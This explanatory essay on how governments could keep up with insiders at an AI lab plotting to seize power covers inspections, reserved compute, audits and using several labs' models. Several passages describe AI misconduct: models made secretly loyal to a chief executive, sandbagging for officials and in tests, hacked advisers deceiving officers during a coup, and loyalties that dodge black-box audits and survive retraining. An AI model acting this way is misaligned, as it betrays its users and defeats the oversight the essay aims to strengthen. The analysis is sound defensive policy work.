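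Seizing a state takes more than one break-in. Plotters who had to break into eight systems, with an independent 65 percent chance at each, would get into all eight only about 3 percent of the time. If all eight ran the same software and one flaw opened them all, the chance would be 65 percent again. Forethought warns that a country's military systems could share flaws in this way if AI from a single lab designs most of them in a hurry and reuses the same techniques.

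Defenders can also read their own source code, disconnect a network and restore it from backups. Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that a person controls and that works regardless of what the weapon's AI does. These measures need few copies of a model or none. Having an older model handicaps defenders more than having few copies, because it may miss a vulnerability that the attackers' newer model finds.

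### A campaign of persuasion and lobbying

A lab could use its best model to win over legislators about to vote on regulating it. Officials might struggle to recognise this as an attempt to gain power, since lobbying is legal. The size of the danger is also uncertain, because Forethought describes scenarios of AI persuasion but does not measure how persuasive any model is.

A government would defend itself better by giving legislators independent help in checking what lobbyists tell them than by trying to match the lab's output. Matching it would be pointless, because voters and politicians can read only so much, and it would be alarming for a government to send AI-written messages to its own citizens. Ten copies of the model for each of the 535 members of Congress, working 2,000 hours a year at the $11 an hour implied by the British test, would cost about $118 million a year. A slightly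 older model would probably do, since most of the work is finding out who paid for a study or what a clause in a bill would change. An older model would not be enough if newer ones could manipulate people in ways it could not detect.

Persuasion may matter most during the few hours of a coup. According to Forethought, plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they already have. In one of its scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser because it is the best available, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the army supports the coup. Officers would be harder to deceive if they also had an adviser from another lab or their colleagues' home telephone numbers.

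### A hidden advance in AI research

A government's own AI helps least against a lab that secretly makes a much better model, because officials can't prepare for abilities they haven't heard of. They need to discover the lab's research early enough to prepare, but they don't need to repeat it. How early they discover it depends on how often somebody checks what the lab is doing.

If AI makes research *u* times as fast, a gap of *t* days between inspections can hide *u* × *t* days of ordinary progress. To keep hidden progress below six months, inspectors must come every 182/*u* days. That is every three months if AI makes research twice as fast, and about every two days if it makes research 84 times as fast, which is the AI Futures forecast for AI that beats top experts. The formula somewhat overstates hidden progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, but occasional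 visits would clearly no longer be enough.

Software could do most of the monitoring. An older model can read logs of what a newer one did and flag unauthorised jobs, though it may miss work it doesn't understand. Accurate and complete logs are harder to get. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice asks labs to describe how they use a model to develop others, but insiders would leave out any use they wanted to hide. Announcements can lag behind internal access even without a plot. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

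| Attempt | Would fewer copies do? | Would a slightly older model do? | What else the defence needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on state systems | Probably, if the search starts early | Often not, because it may miss the flaw that matters | Time for repairs, varied software, backups |
| Persuasion and lobbying | Yes | Probably | Several independent advisers, and disclosure of who is paying |
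| Hidden advance in AI research | Yes, for reading logs | Only while it can follow the newer model's work | A right to inspect the lab |

### Drawing on several labs

A lab mostly relies on its own model, while a government can use every lab's. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded its classified AI work to eight companies (DefenseScoop, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its unclassified platform at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). According to Vincent, Emil Michael defended using several models by saying that the leading company changes every month and "maybe every week". A military with one supplier could easily end up relying on a company that has fallen behind.

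A government could get much of one lab's output by reserving a small share of the chips at several labs. If five labs are the same size and it has reserved a tenth of the chips at each, it can run half as many copies as any one lab could with all its chips. With an exponent of 0.5, that gives it about 70 percent of that lab's output. If one lab turns hostile and cuts it off, it still has about 63 percent. Using several models also helps because they make different mistakes. Three models that each find 70 percent of a system's flaws would together find 97 percent if their misses were unrelated. The real gain is probably smaller, because labs train their models in similar ways.

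This works only while the labs' models are similarly capable. If one lab pulls far ahead, some tasks will be possible only for its model, and if four weaker models each have no chance of finding a flaw, using all four won't help. Every office will also want the best model. Forethought thinks the leader could then become the main supplier of AI for designing military systems, and the only organisation with the expertise to vet that AI. Buying weapons from several contractors would not help if they all used the leader's AI to design them.

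Governments can make this more likely by accident. Anthropic is not among the Pentagon's eight companies, so the Pentagon has one fewer independent source of frontier models. Merging the labs into one national project would leave no other lab to compare it with.

### When the lab builds the model that checks it

All these models come from companies that the government may one day have to restrain. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system's hidden tendency to serve one person while appearing to serve its users. If AI systems did all of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her, and that model could do the same to its successor. Years later, the army might install a later version that had passed every security test but was still loyal to the executive.

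Without attacking anyone, a disloyal model could do its best for the chief executive and hold back for officials, by missing one flaw in twenty or recommending a slightly worse plan. It could also deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimated it. A government could then have the same weights as the insiders, from the same day and on its own chips, and still get less from the model. Premise 3 of the argument for equality, that the same model gives both sides the same capacity, would be false even if copies, staff and tools were equal.

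There is no public evidence that any lab has secretly planted a loyalty in a model. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this would be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent model, because it would take a lot of technical work. It becomes less difficult as AI takes over that work.

Cruder cheating is easier to catch. If a lab delivers a weaker model under the same name, the government can compute a digital fingerprint of its copy and compare it with one that auditors took straight after training. But this check won't detect a loyalty that the lab's own copy also contains, because the fingerprints will match.

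An agency can also check a lab's model against a rival's by giving both the same job and investigating when one finds much less. A single difference proves little, since models have different strengths. A model that regularly did worse for officials than for ordinary customers would be more suspicious. Rivals' models can also be used to monitor each other in sensitive systems, but it's hard to use a weak model to check whether a much stronger one performed as well as it could.

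Audits that test only a model's behaviour seem to be weak. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that, in small models, five standard tests never exposed a planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew whom to ask about, and rarely even then. Checking the training data worked better, though Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated data might evade it. They did not try methods that look inside a model, which may also work better. A government that gets the weights should therefore also ask for the training data and the records of how the lab built the model. Forethought proposes that auditors also see the code and its edit history.

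For now, the Pentagon gets some of its warnings from the companies that sell it the models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to forecast the risks from future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest. The forecasts are still useful because each lab knows the most about its own next model.

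### What could be added to access

| Addition | Gap it closes | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute | Too few copies | Chips that lose value every year | More copies of an old model may still fail |
| Government-run copies | The lab can watch the service or end it | Secure data centres and people to run them | They go out of date without new deliveries |
| Seconded engineers | Less skill with the model | Salaries and security clearances | The lab can recall them |
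| Right to train the model further | Refusals, and a poor fit with government work | Chips, data and experts | Agencies must repeat much of the work for each checkpoint |
| Same-day checkpoints | Delay | Much faster security reviews | They cover only models the lab declares |
| Limits on internal-only use | Insiders' exclusive access | Slower research or riskier releases | Inspectors would struggle to enforce them |

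OpenAI argued for reserved compute in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026, four days after the New York Times report on the spy agencies' chip shortage. In it, Lehane (2026) called for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which protects the United States against interruptions in oil supply.

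Lehane concedes there are differences. The biggest is that oil keeps for decades, while chips may be too old for the best models within a few years. If $9 billion worth of chips lasted four years, the reserve would lose more than $2 billion in value a year, whether or not anyone used it. It would make sense to use the chips for everyday work and clear that work off them in an emergency. Although the letter calls for "refreshable" compute, it gives no size or price. OpenAI would also benefit if the government could run more of its models.

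Chips are also scarce. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls their production a "binding constraint" on new computing capacity in 2026 and says building more factories takes years. Under a cheaper arrangement, cloud companies could promise chips to the government for emergencies, as American airlines promise planes to the military under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. But the companies might not be able to handle classified work, and the emergency might be a conflict with the company that owns the chips.

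Government-run copies deal with that problem. Lehane's example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer. By the time the laboratory announced this on 28 August 2025, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5. OpenAI could not switch off the laboratory's copy, but the copy was behind the public version almost from the start.

Seconded engineers could help agencies get more from such copies. According to The Intercept, OpenAI agreed in a contract dated 27 February to place engineers inside the military, possibly including combatant commands. These engineers would have a conflict of interest if the government's opponent were their employer. Permanent government staff would be safer, but *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling investments make it hard for the government to compete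 with industry. Mahmood proposes a part-time "Tech Force Reserve", which could attract people who won't leave their companies, though some of those companies might be the ones the government is worried about.

Without the right to train a model further, a government has to ask the lab to change it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase came from a draft and that the company had rejected it. With training rights, the Pentagon could have reduced the refusals itself, including any that protected citizens from surveillance. Labs also worry that outsiders who train their models might learn commercial secrets. According to one reply to *Model access for third-parties*, that risk is manageable if far fewer outsiders than employees have training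 rights. Further training would not reliably remove a secret loyalty from a model, since research has found that planted behaviour can survive it.

Same-day checkpoints would require labs to agree and agencies to work much faster than they do now. ChatGPT was due on the Pentagon's unclassified platform in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*) but arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). To install a checkpoint on the day it appears, an agency would have to automate those tests or approve a series of versions in advance. Either would make a planted loyalty easier to miss.

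Limits on internal-only use are different because they hold the insiders back. A law could, for example, forbid a lab to use a model internally for more than 30 days without offering it to agencies and other trusted users. If those users included the public, the rule would conflict with the government's own caution. The government delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. Offering the model to legislators, auditors and evaluators at rival labs would avoid most of that conflict. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a lab produces many checkpoints and could call any of them an experiment.

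### Two governments compared

In this example, two governments face insiders at the same lab, who are using 100,000 copies of its newest model to work on a plot. One government has only access, through the lab's servers, to a three-month-old checkpoint. The other has all six additions. The figures for copies and quality are assumptions, and the output figures use the formula with an exponent of 0.5.

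| | Access alone | Access with all six additions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it can run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of running them for a year, at $11 an hour each | $96 million | $960 million |
| Quality of each copy's work, compared with the lab's | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total output, compared with the insiders' | 5 percent | 28 percent |
| Time to search 10,000 networks like the British test network, a dozen times each | 11 weeks | 8 days |
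| What happens if the lab ends the service | Work stops at once | Work continues on the last checkpoint |

The better-equipped government is still far from equal to the insiders, and it would probably lose any contest that depended on how much work each side did. But with the insiders' own model, it can finish a first search of its networks in eight days, and it may have time to repair the worst flaws before the insiders attack. The other government needs 11 weeks, and its older model may never find the flaw the insiders plan to use. The two governments are closer in their ability to resist persuasion, since even 1,000 copies are enough to give every member of Congress an assistant.

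The additions also bring a new danger, because a government that runs the lab's model throughout its networks has more to lose if the model is secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive. The government would be safer if it replaced some of its 10,000 copies with rival labs' models, even slightly worse ones.

The extra $864 million a year in computing gives a government very little protection against a hidden advance in AI research. Insiders with a secret model would not hand it over, and they would also break a law limiting internal use. The poorer government could protect itself against this threat better than the richer one if it hired a few dozen inspectors and won the right to read the lab's logs.
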